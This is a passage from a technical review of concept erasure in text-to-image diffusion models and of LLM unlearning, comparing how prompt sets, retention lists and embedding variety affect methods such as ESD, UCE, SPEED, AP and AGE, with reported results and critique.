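| Cybersecurity | 17.3 | 17.4 to 17.8 | 16.9 |
| Harry Potter | 28.1 | Not tested | 21.7 |

Variety helped for two subjects and made little difference for cybersecurity. Even for biosecurity, the most repetitive set scored slightly higher than two more varied ones. For Harry Potter, excerpts from the novels did worse than either textbook, averaging 15.9 over the same models and methods. The test questions were about the story, and a text that explains the story from many angles may cover the answers better.

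The useful amount of variety probably depends on the target. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish forgetting a whole domain, such as the Harry Potter universe, from forgetting a single statement. They had the target model write its own forget texts and stopped when new texts no longer changed the collection's average meaning much. A domain took several rounds, but one round of rephrasing was often enough for a single statement, because a paraphrase changes the meaning little. Their forget set for Harry Potter was about half the size of earlier ones and more varied.

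That difference resembles the one between an actor and a broad target such as nudity. But the stopping rule has the same weakness as the prompt-bank curve in TICoE, because it measures similarity between embeddings rather than the effect of an edit.

Several methods now routinely include paraphrases. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) prepares five for each TOFU question and draws one at random at every step. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also uses five, and trains for 10 epochs with them or 60 without. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) reports that varied paraphrases improve both removal and general performance, but it uses them to help reconstruct the full model's gradients from those of a small add-on, so the benefit may not carry over to ordinary training. These papers don't establish that five is the right number, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the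 small prompt sets for images.

### How a text corpus differs from a prompt set

A coreset of 30 articles is not comparable to a set of 30 image prompts. An article contains hundreds of words, and RMU trains on the model's internal response to each word, so even six articles supply thousands of training signals. A six-word image prompt supplies one embedding, although the noise changes at every training step. RMU and NPO also use the retain set, rather than matched pairs, to protect other content.

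A prompt set is also written for the purpose by someone who knows what each prompt contains, whereas a forget set for a song or a book has to stand in for text scattered across the training data. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) use the term *corpus footprint* for all the places that may support the model's reproduction of a work. For the song "Never Gonna Give You Up", they found matching passages in at least 147 documents in one training collection, with copies in unexpected places such as a restaurant review and a file of computer code. A footprint can also include text older than the work. Part of a recent song by The Weeknd matched older text because it quotes a poem from 1910.

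Jha and colleagues cite the coreset study as evidence that the contents of a forget set matter, but they object that such work starts with the unwanted texts already available. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs and 50 books. It starts with a request to suppress 50 works, and a search program chooses the training text. A passage counts as reproducible if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 100 characters.

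They ran three unlearning methods on the same retrieved forget sets: RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and UNDIAL, which trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions. The figures are averages over three language models.

| Method | Reduction in requested passages | Reduction in other passages |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |

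As with the shared prompt bank for "gun", the same material produced very different results depending on the method. None of the three methods was selective, though. Giving SimNPO the exact test passages instead of search results raised its reduction to 100%, but also removed 84.9% of the passages that should have stayed. Jha and colleagues suspect the works share too much of their supporting text.

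This is the overlap problem from the toy model, but here more examples cannot fix it. Writing prompts for an image model is easier, because the writer can vary the shared context between prompts and repeat it in the anchor prompts.

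## Choosing the prompts that protect other concepts

Fine-tuning prompts and their anchors determine what an edit removes, while a separately chosen retention set lists the concepts to leave unchanged. Matched pairs protect only the context they mention, so an edit that removes garbage trucks can still degrade images of fire engines unless the retention set includes them. However, in some closed-form methods each protected concept further constrains the edit, and too long a list can make both erasure and preservation worse.

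The simplest option is to protect nothing, as the original ESD does, or to protect only a neutral prompt such as "a photo". Other methods protect a broad list of everyday concepts or a short list of concepts closely related to the target. AP and AGE search during training for the concepts most at risk from the erasure.

### Which concepts need protection

In the AP study, Bui and colleagues erased "nudity" and "garbage truck" separately. They generated 200 images for each of a range of other concepts before and after the edit, and compared how well the images matched their prompts. Erasing "nudity" harmed "women", "men" and "person", and erasing "garbage truck" harmed "boat", "car" and "bus". The empty prompt and "a photo" hardly changed in either case, so there was little need to protect them.

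They then erased "garbage truck" again, protecting a different single concept each time. Protecting "road" preserved other concepts better than protecting the empty prompt. The best choice was whichever concept the edit was changing most at that moment.

Similarity between text embeddings is an unreliable way to find the concepts that erasure is likely to damage. Apart from "naked", the concept closest to "nudity" in this test was the empty prompt, which was damaged least. Lists of nearest words also contain many unrelated words. The 50 common English words closest to "garbage truck" include "truck" and "bus", but also "vegetable", "divorce" and "yeah".

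Pictures may be a better guide. To choose test concepts for the AGE study, Bui and colleagues generated 500 pictures of a garbage truck with the unedited model and looked at a classifier's top ten labels for each. "Moving van" was among the ten for 244 pictures, "fire engine" for 188, "ambulance" for 97 and "school bus" for 33.

### Why protected concepts take up room

The main argument against a long list comes from *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a closed-form method. UCE makes preservation one term in its objective, so it accepts some change to protected concepts in return for better erasure. SPEED aims to prevent such changes by requiring $Dp=0$ for the embedding $p$ of every protected concept, where $D$ is the change to a weight matrix.

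A change of this kind acts only on directions at right angles to all the protected embeddings. These directions form what the paper calls the null space, and their number is

$$\dim(\text{null space})=d_0-\text{rank}(C_0)$$

where $d_0$ is the number of dimensions in an embedding, and the rank of $C_0$, the matrix of protected embeddings, is the number of independent ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768 dimensions, so 100 independent concepts leave 668. For artistic styles, SPEED starts with a list of 1,734 names, enough to use up all 768.

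Li and colleagues also offer a proof that UCE's preservation error can never reach zero. The proof leaves out one case, since the error is zero when the target is at right angles to every protected concept. Real text embeddings usually overlap, though, so the argument still applies in practice.

A small example with invented numbers shows how protection affects an edit. Suppose embeddings have five dimensions and the target is $e=(3,2,1,1,0)$. Five other concepts each have length 1 and lie along one axis, so concept 1 overlaps most with the target and concept 5 not at all. As in SPEED, the edit minimises the erasure error plus the squared size of the weight change. The solution is

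$$D=\frac{d\,\tilde e^{\top}}{1+\|\tilde e\|_2^2},\qquad d=W(a-e)$$

where $d$ is the intended change in the target's output, $a$ is the anchor, and $\tilde e$ is the part of $e$ at right angles to the protected concepts. The last two columns give changes as shares of $d$.

| Protected concepts | Dimensions left | Change to the target | Change to concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
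| 5 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting concept 5 does not weaken the erasure, because the edit never affected that concept. The number of dimensions left therefore matters less than how much of the target lies in them. In the last row, one dimension remains, but the target has no component in it, so the edit does nothing.

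An incomplete list of close relatives can also harm the ones left off it, as the last column shows. While concept 4 is unprotected, the edit's effect on it grows with each relative added to the list, from 6% of the intended change to 50%.

### How SPEED shortens the list

When a long list leaves no exact null space, a method can still edit along directions where the protected embeddings have only small components. AlphaEdit, an earlier method for editing language models, does this, but its edits slightly change the concepts they should protect. SPEED uses the same approximation and adds three techniques to limit these changes.

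1. **Filter the list.** SPEED computes the edit without any protection, measures how far it would shift each listed concept's output, and keeps the concepts with an above-average shift.
2. **Add variants.** It makes ten noisy copies of each remaining embedding and filters them in the same way. The noise runs only along the direction to which the weight matrix responds least, so the copies keep nearly the same meaning.
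3. **Fix two embeddings that every image uses.** These are the marker at the start of each prompt and the empty prompt, which the sampler uses alongside the user's prompt.

For a single target, the shift in the first remedy works out as

$$\|Dp\|_2^2=\|d\|_2^2\,\frac{(e\cdot p)^2}{(1+\|e\|_2^2)^2}$$

The filter therefore ranks concepts by how strongly their embeddings overlap with the target's. This measure is close to the text similarity that proved unreliable in the AP study. The two findings are compatible because the formula gives the exact shift inside one edited layer, while the AP study compared generated images after an output-based edit.

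Li and colleagues tested the remedies by erasing Van Gogh's style. The CLIP-t score for Van Gogh was 28.75 before the edit. FID here compares the edited model's images with the original model's, and lower is better in every column.

| Version | Van Gogh, CLIP-t | Four other artists, FID | Everyday captions, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null space only | 27.20 | 50.43 | 26.33 |
| With the two fixed embeddings | 27.20 | 48.17 | 24.95 |
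| With the filter as well | 26.68 | 38.02 | 20.57 |
| With random variants as well | 26.30 | 32.62 | 20.99 |
| With directed variants instead | 26.29 | 29.35 | 20.36 |

The filter produced the largest single gain for the other artists and also improved erasure. This fits the null-space argument, since a shorter list left more room. But adding variants then also helped, even though it lengthened the list. Even random noise, which Li and colleagues expected to waste room, produced more than half the improvement that directed noise did. Covering the area around endangered concepts seems worth some of the room it takes up.

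In further tests, a moderately strict filter worked best. Loosening it worsened both erasure and preservation, while tightening it improved erasure but worsened preservation because the list no longer covered enough. Preservation improved as the number of variants per concept increased to ten, but declined at 20.

The choice of which weights to edit mattered about as much as the prompt list. Editing both the key and value matrices resulted in an average FID of 42.0 for the other artists, compared with 29.4 when editing only the value matrices, with almost identical erasure.

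SPEED's most striking result came from erasing 100 celebrities at once. A face recogniser still identified 85.5% of images of 100 other celebrities, compared with 89.7% before the edit and 20.9% after UCE. But those 100 others were exactly the people in the retention set, so the test shows that protection works for people on the list without measuring what happens to anyone left off it, which is the concern raised in the small example. There was some damage elsewhere, as FID on everyday captions rose from 30.0 with ten celebrities erased to 45.0 with 100.

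### Searching for concepts during training

At each training step, AP searches a pool of candidate concepts and protects one of them, so a larger pool does not add constraints as a longer list does in SPEED. Bui and colleagues normally search the 100 words closest to the target, but they also tried smaller pools when erasing five objects.

| Pool | ESR-1 | ESR-5 | PSR-1 | PSR-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
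| 100 words | 98.7% | 95.6% | 63.8% | 83.0% |
| 50 words | 96.9% | 91.5% | 63.3% | 81.4% |
| 20 words | 96.8% | 92.8% | 63.3% | 80.9% |

Cutting the pool from 100 words to 20 lowered ESR-1 by about 2 points, ESR-5 by about 3 and PSR-5 by about 2. Part of this difference may be chance, since each setting has only one result and the pool of 50 had a lower ESR-5 than the pool of 20. Increasing the search steps per update from two to eight did more damage than shrinking the pool, lowering PSR-5 from 83.0% to 71.0%.

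The source of the candidates also affects the results. The figures above come from searching a list of 3,000 common English words. When the researchers searched CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408 tokens instead, PSR-5 rose to 87.2% and ESR-5 fell slightly to 94.8%. AP searched only the 100 closest entries in both cases, so the difference comes from which candidates it found.

The AGE study includes a harder test of vocabularies, in which Bui and colleagues erased 25 objects at once and measured preservation on 25 similar and 50 unrelated objects. They compared the 3,000 common words with a much smaller hand-made list of related words, such as "dog", "car" and "instrument". The table gives the share of images for which a classifier's top five predictions included the right object.

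| Group | Erased objects: common words | Erased objects: hand-made list | Similar objects: common words | Similar objects: hand-made list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 11.8% | 7.6% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Trucks and other vehicles | 9.8% | 6.4% | 78.6% | 96.4% |
| Musical instruments | 12.8% | 16.0% | 34.8% | 84.8% |
| Buildings | 53.0% | 74.8% | 86.6% | 95.2% |
| Electronic devices | 11.8% | 52.0% | 35.6% | 80.0% |

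For dogs and vehicles, the hand-made list was better at both erasing and preserving. For instruments, it raised preservation by 50 points and lowered erasure by 3 points. The results for buildings and devices are less convincing, because much of the better preservation may reflect a weaker edit. Over all 75 objects to be kept, PSR-5 was 91.8% with the hand-made list and 73.9% with the common words.

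The list does not have to be short to achieve this result. The 1,000 ImageNet class names also reached a PSR-5 of 91.8%, with slightly weaker erasure than the hand-made list (an ESR-5 of 65.6% versus 68.6%). Both lists name concrete things, whereas many of the common words describe nothing that can be drawn. Since AGE searches only the 100 closest entries in any vocabulary, the test compares the lists' contents more than their length. Some of the gain may come from better anchors, which the same search also chooses.

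### Sibling concepts

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses concepts closely related to the target before the edit begins. These *sibling exclusive concepts* belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features, such as another dog breed when the target is "corgi". In tests on ten targets, erasure damaged such concepts substantially more than randomly chosen ones.

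SELECT uses a language model to generate candidate concepts and drops those that share too many associations with the target. It then puts each remaining candidate into prompts written for the target and ranks them by how natural a language model judges the resulting sentences to be. The top candidate becomes the anchor, and the next ones go on the retention list.

Neither criterion measures how much the edit will harm a concept. The edit will not necessarily harm a sibling that fits naturally into a sentence, and the first filter may remove the siblings most at risk, because they share the most with the target. SPEED's filter addresses the problem more directly by keeping the concepts that a trial edit shifts most.

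The researchers combined SELECT with SPEED and erased nine objects, including a cat, a banana and a garbage truck. The fixed anchors in the table were general words such as "sky" and "ground".

| Images classified as the prompted concept | Fixed anchor | SELECT |
|---|---|---|
| Erased object | 35.6% | 0.5% |
| Its synonyms and variants | 44.1% | 7.6% |
| Neighbouring concepts | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Random other concepts | 94.6% | 97.0% |

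Erasure improved greatly, while the score for neighbours rose by only one point. SELECT changes the anchor and the retention set together, so these figures do not separate their effects. The better anchor probably explains most of the gain in erasure, and the protected siblings may have kept the stronger edit from spreading.

Zhang and colleagues also tried SELECT with Orthogonal Concept Erasure, a closed-form method that multiplies the weights by an orthogonal transformation instead of adding a change to them. The fixed anchor and SELECT both removed bananas, but the example pictures of other fruit looked better with SELECT. These few pictures are weak evidence, and they don't show how many concepts this method should protect.

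Sibling concepts are harder to use when there are many targets, because a sibling concept for one celebrity may be another celebrity on the list for removal. For large sets of celebrities and styles, Zhang and colleagues therefore protected a fixed list of 100 others. Checking the retention set against the full list of targets would catch any overlap.

### How long the list should be

Adding protected concepts helps when the edit would otherwise damage them and they differ enough from the target that the edit can still change it. The drawbacks of a longer list depend on the method. In SPEED, added concepts shrink the null space, which leaves less room for the edit. In UCE, each concept adds a term to the preservation sum, so a long list favors preservation over erasure unless the sum is given a lower weight. An output-based method that draws one protected prompt per step trains on each prompt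 less often as the list grows.

In all three cases, unrelated concepts are the first to cut because the edit hardly affects them. The exception is any other concept that appears in the target prompts, since training on those prompts can damage it.

The following set for "garbage truck" is an illustration, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Candidate | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
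| Moving van, fire engine, school bus | Classifier often confuses them with the target | Protect |
| Car | Suffered when AP's researchers erased the target | Protect |
| Road | Protecting it helped other concepts | Protect |
| Empty prompt | The sampler uses it for every image | Protect |
| Ambulance, boat | Also likely to suffer | Keep for testing |
| Trash truck, refuse truck | Unedited model draws a garbage truck for them | Use as target prompts |
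| Vegetable, divorce | Close in text only | Leave out |

Ambulance and boat are deliberately left off the list. If they get worse while the protected vehicles stay intact, the edit may have shifted its damage to related concepts that the list doesn't protect. The next step is to add other vehicles to the list, such as a tractor or a delivery van, and run the edit again from the original weights. If garbage trucks then start to reappear, the list has become too restrictive, and the first entries to remove are those that change least in a trial edit without protection.

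## Adding variety when the weights are edited in closed form

A closed-form method such as UCE calculates its new weights all at once, so it has no training steps over which to spread varied prompts. Pham and colleagues report that whole contextual prompts often make such a method forget far too much, so for UCE they vary the embedding of the name instead of the sentence around it. When they erased ten celebrities, this improved erasure but made the other celebrities less recognisable, and random noise worked better.

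### Why whole prompts can wreck the model

The text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. In "Henry Cavill waving", the vector for "waving" also carries some information about Cavill, so an edit that maps this vector to "a man" changes how the model draws waving. Output-based methods face the same mixing, but they copy the noise predictions that the original model makes for an anchor prompt, which lead to a plausible picture. A closed-form method only matches vectors inside separate layers, so its new matrices can solve the equations and still leave the model unable to produce coherent images for other prompts.

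Pham and colleagues give no figures for UCE with whole prompts. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from erasing 50 celebrities with several methods.

| Model | Other celebrities recognised | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.9% | 14.0 |
| ESD-x | 10.4% | 14.4 |
| UCE | 1.4% | 97.1 |
| SPEED | 73.8% | 14.0 |

ESD-x lost almost as many faces as UCE but still drew everyday scenes well, which fits the argument. But SPEED is also a closed-form method, and its null-space constraint prevented the wider damage.

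Whole prompts do not always cause harm. The closed-form stage of *TRCE* used 300 of them, in matched pairs, with little loss of image quality. MACE matches the words around the target's name one by one. It maps "waving" next to the target's name to "waving" next to a general word, which removes the trace of the target but keeps the action.

### Which vector stands for the name

Seo and colleagues point out that in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of a name holds most of the information about the concept. "A photo of Henry Cavill gesturing" and "A photo of Henry Cavill waving" therefore give exactly the same vector for "Cavill". If a method uses only that vector, 20 such prompts are 20 copies of one example. Added words change the vector only if they come before the name.

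UCE, which edits only the last token of a phrase, would edit "waving" if it received "Henry Cavill waving".

Editing only the last token can also be the wrong choice when the phrase is just a name. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used UCE to replace "golf ball" with "sphere". The edit changed only "ball", so the prompt now amounted to "golf sphere", and a classifier still recognised a golf ball in 12% of the images. Editing every token of the name lowered that rate to 2% and reduced the loss of accuracy on other objects from 20.8 to 16.2 points.

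### Diversified Embedding Mixup

Pham and colleagues call their version for closed-form methods *Diversified Embedding Mixup*. It works as follows.

1. Choose a few concepts related to the target. The main experiments used five per target, such as "a man" and "a human" for Cavill or "a device" for a cassette player.
2. Find the positions of the target's tokens in the prompt.
3. At those positions, blend the target's vectors with those of the related concepts. The weight α, normally 0.999, is the target's share. Leave all other positions unchanged.
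4. Map the result to the anchor, as UCE normally does.
5. Add the related concepts to the retention set, so that blending them into the target does not erase them too.

If $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are the related concepts and the subscript $i$ marks a position in the prompt, the blended embedding is

$$f_i=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\tau(c_e)_i+(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tau(r_j)_i & \text{if } i \text{ belongs to the name}\\[2ex]\tau(c_e)_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

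The table shows this for "a photo of Henry Cavill" with two related concepts, "a man" and "an actor". Pham and colleagues do not explain how they align concepts of different lengths. The example is based on the assumption that each concept replaces the name in the same template.

| Token | Blended vector at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|
| Start marker, "a", "photo", "of" | Unchanged |
| "Henry" | 99.9% "Henry", 0.05% "a", 0.05% "an" |
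| "Cavill" | 99.9% "Cavill", 0.05% "man", 0.05% "actor" |
| End marker and padding | Unchanged |

The formula averages over the related concepts, so it produces one blended vector per token, however many concepts go in. Read literally, it moves the target's embedding slightly and adds no variety. The description of the experiments instead mentions five sets, each mixing the name with one concept, which would give five vectors. Either way, a longer list changes the blend little, which may be one reason UCE's results for Cavill were so similar with 5 and 50 prompts.

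### Ten celebrities and a rival made of noise

Pham and colleagues tested several values of α on the ten-celebrity task. They also replaced the related concepts with random Gaussian noise.

| Version | Erasure: GPT-score | Preservation: GPT-score | Preservation: CLIP-i | Preservation: CLIP-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, keyword | 4.48% | 31.42% | 62.90 | 23.97 |
| Related concepts, α = 0.999 | 2.83% | 24.40% | 66.92 | 24.57 |
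| Related concepts, α = 0.99 | 2.79% | 23.00% | 64.60 | 23.95 |
| Related concepts, α = 0.95 | 3.05% | 15.37% | 60.58 | 22.32 |
| Related concepts, α = 0.9 | 2.53% | 13.10% | 60.09 | 21.88 |
| Related concepts, α = 0.8 | 2.46% | 10.07% | 57.84 | 20.86 |
| Random noise, α = 0.999 | 2.85% | 36.95% | 69.40 | 25.30 |

At the recommended setting of 0.999, the likeness of the erased celebrities fell by more than a third, but the other celebrities also lost 7 points on the GPT-score. Pham and colleagues consider preservation improved because the other three of the four measures, the CLIP scores and LPIPS, got better. For celebrities, however, the GPT-score is the most relevant measure, because a portrait can resemble the original in pose, clothing and background and still show a different person's face.

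Random noise erased the ten celebrities about as well as related concepts did and preserved the others better on every measure. It also beat keyword UCE on every erasure and preservation measure. The 12.5-point gap between noise and related concepts is much larger than the roughly 2-point mismatch between the paper's repeated scores for Cavill.

### How much variety the blend adds

To justify such a high α, Pham and colleagues give an approximate formula for the cosine similarity between the name's embedding $x$ and the blend $y$:

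$$\cos(x,y)\approx\frac{\alpha\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2\|x\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)^2d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, 768 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The paper does not state the length of $x$. If it is $\sqrt{768}\approx27.7$, the name's entries are on average as large as those of the noise, and the cosine at α = 0.999 is 0.9999995, an angle of 0.06 degrees. If the length were only 1, the angle would still be just 1.6 degrees. A related concept moves the name's embedding less than random noise does if the concept's embedding is as long as the name's and points partly in the same direction.

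That is a tiny part of the region a concept occupies. In the noise test on the unedited model, most images still showed the concept at a noise ratio of 0.3. If the two ratios are comparable, that noise was 300 times as strong as the noise here. The blend seems unlikely to prepare an edit for synonyms or new contexts.

The scores also suggest that the blend is not the main cause of the improvement. Mixing in the related concepts at a share of 0.1% lowered the erasure score by 1.65 points, while raising their share to 20% lowered it by only another 0.37. If the blend were mainly responsible, the larger increase should have had more effect.

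Two other changes could explain the jump. The first is the weight of the erasure term, which counts five times as much if UCE receives five nearly identical vectors for each celebrity. This would also explain why noise and related concepts erased equally well, provided the noise version used five vectors too. The second is the longer retention set. With "a man" and "an actor" protected, the edit has to rely more on features that distinguish Cavill from men and actors in general, and other celebrities may share those features. This would resemble the small example for SPEED, in which protecting some relatives of the target increased the damage to the one left unprotected.

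Both explanations are conjectures, but they would be easy to test with two runs that the study does not include. One would use α = 1 with the related concepts in the retention set, and the other would use α = 1 with each target counted five times.

Pham and colleagues instead argue that related concepts are entangled with other concepts, so blending them in spreads the edit, whereas a random vector is not tied to anything. But a 0.1% share is too small for entanglement to matter much. They also argue that a high α lets the text encoder identify the target while still adding enough diversity. However, the blending happens after the text encoder has finished, and the cosine formula shows only that the blend stays close to the name, not that the remaining difference is useful.

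They also caution against generalizing from one experiment with noise, and note that noise has no meaning that a retention set could protect. The caution is reasonable, but noise preserved the other celebrities better without that protection, and why it outperformed even keyword UCE remains unexplained.

### Results on other targets

Across all the targets, Diversified Unlearning helped UCE less consistently than it helped ESD or AP. By the researchers' count, it improved results in 19 of 20 comparisons for ESD and AP, but in only five of ten for UCE, with three ties and two losses.

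| Target and measures | Erasure: UCE | Erasure: with mixup | Preservation: UCE | Preservation: with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five objects (ESR-5, PSR-5) | 88.7% | 90.5% | 82.7% | 80.6% |
| Mario (GPT-score, lower is better for erasure) | 21.8% | 26.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Nudity (exposed body parts, CLIP-t on everyday captions) | 253 | 196 | 31.3 | 29.3 |

Mario became harder to erase. His score rose from 17% to 33% on prompts that paired him with another character, and from 77% to 85% on descriptions that left out his name. One of his related concepts was "plumber", and putting it in the retention set makes the edit preserve the model's response to a word that appears in the description, which may help bring him back. A related concept is therefore safe to protect only if the unedited model doesn't draw the target for it, even when the rest of the prompt suggests the target.

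### A distribution built from 2,582 templates

Seo and colleagues take the idea of a region much more literally. They put each name into 2,582 sentence templates written by ChatGPT, such as one in which Chris Evans lights a small fire on a snowy path, and record the vector for the name's last token. Then they fit a probability distribution to these vectors.

Their method trains a small added network that changes the text embeddings before they reach the U-Net's cross-attention layers, so it is not a closed-form edit. It also deliberately damages some of the model's own weights so that anyone who removes the network gets unusable pictures.

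1. Compress the vectors from 768 dimensions to 32.
2. Fit a mixture of four Student's t-distributions. These resemble bell curves but allow for more extreme values.
3. Draw target vectors from the dense part of the cloud, which holds 90% of the probability in the 50-celebrity test.
4. Draw vectors to preserve from the thin outer part, so that nobody has to write a retention set. Random noise vectors supplement them.
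5. Map the target's cloud to a merged cloud for three similar concepts. For Chris Evans, an example that merges Tom Cruise, Leonardo DiCaprio and Chris Hemsworth produces a face that matches none of them.

The size of the dense part controls how much variety the network learns to erase. A face recogniser gave the following results for 50 celebrities.

| Share of the cloud treated as the target | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
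|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.32% | 89.68% |
| 90% | 0.24% | 89.37% |
| 99% | 0.16% | 85.12% |
| 99.9% | 0.16% | 82.52% |

Going from 70% to 90% removed most of the remaining likenesses with almost no loss of preservation. Above 90%, few likenesses were left to remove, but preservation fell by up to 7 points. More variety is not always better, because the edges of one celebrity's region lie close to other people's regions.

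The comparison with training on the name alone shows how little variety mattered for this task.

| Description of the target | Replacement | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | General word | 0.64% | 85.84% |
| Bell-curve mixture | General word | 6.72% | 86.65% |
| Bell-curve mixture | Merged cloud | 8.96% | 89.49% |
| Student's t mixture | General word | 0.17% | 86.48% |
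| Student's t mixture | Merged cloud | 0.24% | 89.37% |

When the replacement was a general word, switching from the name to the t mixture affected only about six of 1,250 test images. Most of the gain in preservation came from the merged cloud. Using a poorly fitting distribution was worse than using none. Samples from the outer part of the bell-curve mixture still looked strongly like the celebrity, so the network was probably learning to preserve the face it was supposed to erase.

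For explicit content, the difference was much larger. A detector found 362 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 91 after word-to-word mapping and 14 with the full method. Many of the test prompts contained no explicit word, so the name alone covered less of the target. The comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because both the replacement and the description of the target changed.

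Seo and colleagues varied the shape of the distribution, the number of dimensions and the number of replacement concepts, but they report no test with fewer templates, so their results do not show whether 200 would have been enough.

Fitting a distribution needs far more examples than an ordinary prompt set contains. Five vectors differ from one another in at most four directions, so they cannot fill 32 dimensions. If each of the four components has a full covariance matrix, the mixture has 2,240 numbers to estimate, with 32 for each component's centre and 528 for its spread. The outer part is especially hard to estimate from a small set, because a tenth of 20 templates is only two examples, compared with about 258 for a set of 2,582.

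An ordinary prompt set only has to supply examples to erase, so the figure of 2,582 is no guide to how many prompts UCE needs. For a closed-form edit, the number of distinct vectors matters more than the number of prompts. Before running the edit, it is worth comparing the vectors the method will use, removing duplicates, and dividing the erasure term by the number that remain, much as *TRCE* (Chen et al.) normalises its loss.

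## Testing the result and recognising failures

An average erasure score can hide where an edit fails. When Pham and colleagues erased five objects with AP, keyword prompts and matched pairs had almost the same average score but failed on different kinds of prompt. Each kind of prompt therefore needs its own score. The bare name is a good first test because it takes only minutes, and a model that fails it needs another edit anyway.

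### Bare names and contexts

The table gives ESR-5 for the five erased objects. Each score is based on 500 prompts. "Contexts" means matched pairs for ESD, AP and AGE, and blended embeddings for UCE.

| Method | Bare name | Scene | Close-up | Mid-range view | Distant view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, keyword | 93.4% | 64.4% | 77.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| ESD, contexts | 69.2% | 86.4% | 85.4% | 81.0% | 88.6% |
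| AP, keyword | 96.6% | 76.2% | 87.8% | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| AP, contexts | 69.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 81.4% | 89.8% |
| AGE, keyword | 81.4% | 57.2% | 68.2% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| AGE, contexts | 96.2% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| UCE, keyword | 86.4% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| UCE, contexts | 87.6% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

The keyword methods have an advantage in the bare-name column, and the matched pairs in the scene column, because each is tested there on the kind of prompt used in its training. The three kinds of view are a fairer test. Added contexts raised average erasure across these views from 73% to 85% for ESD, from 81% to 86% for AP and from 61% to 95% for AGE, but by only one point for UCE.

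None of the prompt-set studies has tested whether adding the bare name to the set fixes the weak bare-name scores. Carter's prompts for Attentional Concept Erasure included the name, but Carter did not try leaving it out.

The weakness does not always appear. AGE with pairs scored 96% on the bare name, and for Mario, pairs improved ESD's result with that prompt, lowering the GPT-score from 9.8% to 0.5%. A direct test would compare a run using 20 pairs with a run using 19 of those pairs plus the bare name.

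If erasure is weak in every context, the training prompts may be too complex. Pham and colleagues used ESD to erase Henry Cavill with 20 prompts at each of four complexity levels. Level 3 prompts, such as one in which Cavill listens to a man beside a bookshelf, gave the best balance of erasure and preservation. With level 4 prompts, such as one in which he jogs across a bridge at dawn beside a man in a campaign T-shirt, erasure was weaker.

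### Descriptions and translations

Adding contexts improved ESD's average GPT-score for Mario from 16.3% to 13.5%, but the average doesn't show that erasure was weaker on the description that omits his name. That description accounted for 88% of his remaining likeness after the edit with contexts.

| Method | Description of Mario: keyword | Description of Mario: contexts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 48.50% | 59.13% |
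| UCE | 77.25% | 84.63% |
| ACE | 1.38% | 5.25% |
| AP | 38.13% | 33.75% |
| AGE | 15.38% | 9.38% |

Three of the five methods got worse, but Pham and colleagues show only AP, which improved, in their main discussion of robustness. Each score is based on 200 images that all came from a single description, so the results may depend on its wording. A better test would use at least ten descriptions.

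Translated prompts can also expose gaps in erasure. In the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, Moon and colleagues translated 1,000 prompts per target into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. After unlearning with Kumari and colleagues' method, erased celebrities appeared in 2.2% of images from English prompts but 12.8% from translated prompts. A celebrity's name usually stays the same in these languages, so the unfamiliar words around it probably caused the failures.

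MACE reduced the share of unsafe images from 64.7% to 34.4% with English prompts. With translated prompts, the edit did not reduce the share, which was 32.2% before and 35.4% after.

### Damage to other concepts

In the object tests, added contexts caused serious damage with two methods.

| Method and target | ESR-5: keyword | ESR-5: contexts | PSR-5: keyword | PSR-5: contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
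| ACE, cassette player | 100% | 100% | 95.3% | 70.8% |
| ACE, garbage truck | 87.4% | 100% | 86.6% | 69.0% |
| ACE, five objects | 82.9% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 56.8% |
| AGE, cassette player | 98.8% | 100% | 95.9% | 94.1% |
| AGE, garbage truck | 58.4% | 100% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| AGE, five objects | 64.5% | 95.4% | 93.5% | 76.1% |

ACE already erased the cassette player perfectly, so the added contexts only worsened preservation. The preservation test included a chain saw, a golf ball and a tench (a fish), none of which resembles a cassette player, so the damage was general. When keyword prompts already remove the target in every kind of test, there is no reason to replace them.

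AGE raised erasure by 31 points on the five objects but lowered preservation by 17, a trade-off that may be worthwhile for some purposes. For the garbage truck, it raised erasure by 42 points and lowered preservation by one.

Pham and colleagues call AGE's loss slight without mentioning ACE. They also don't explain why ACE did so badly with objects, although it preserved other characters well when they erased Mario. Good results with a face or a character therefore don't guarantee good results with an object.

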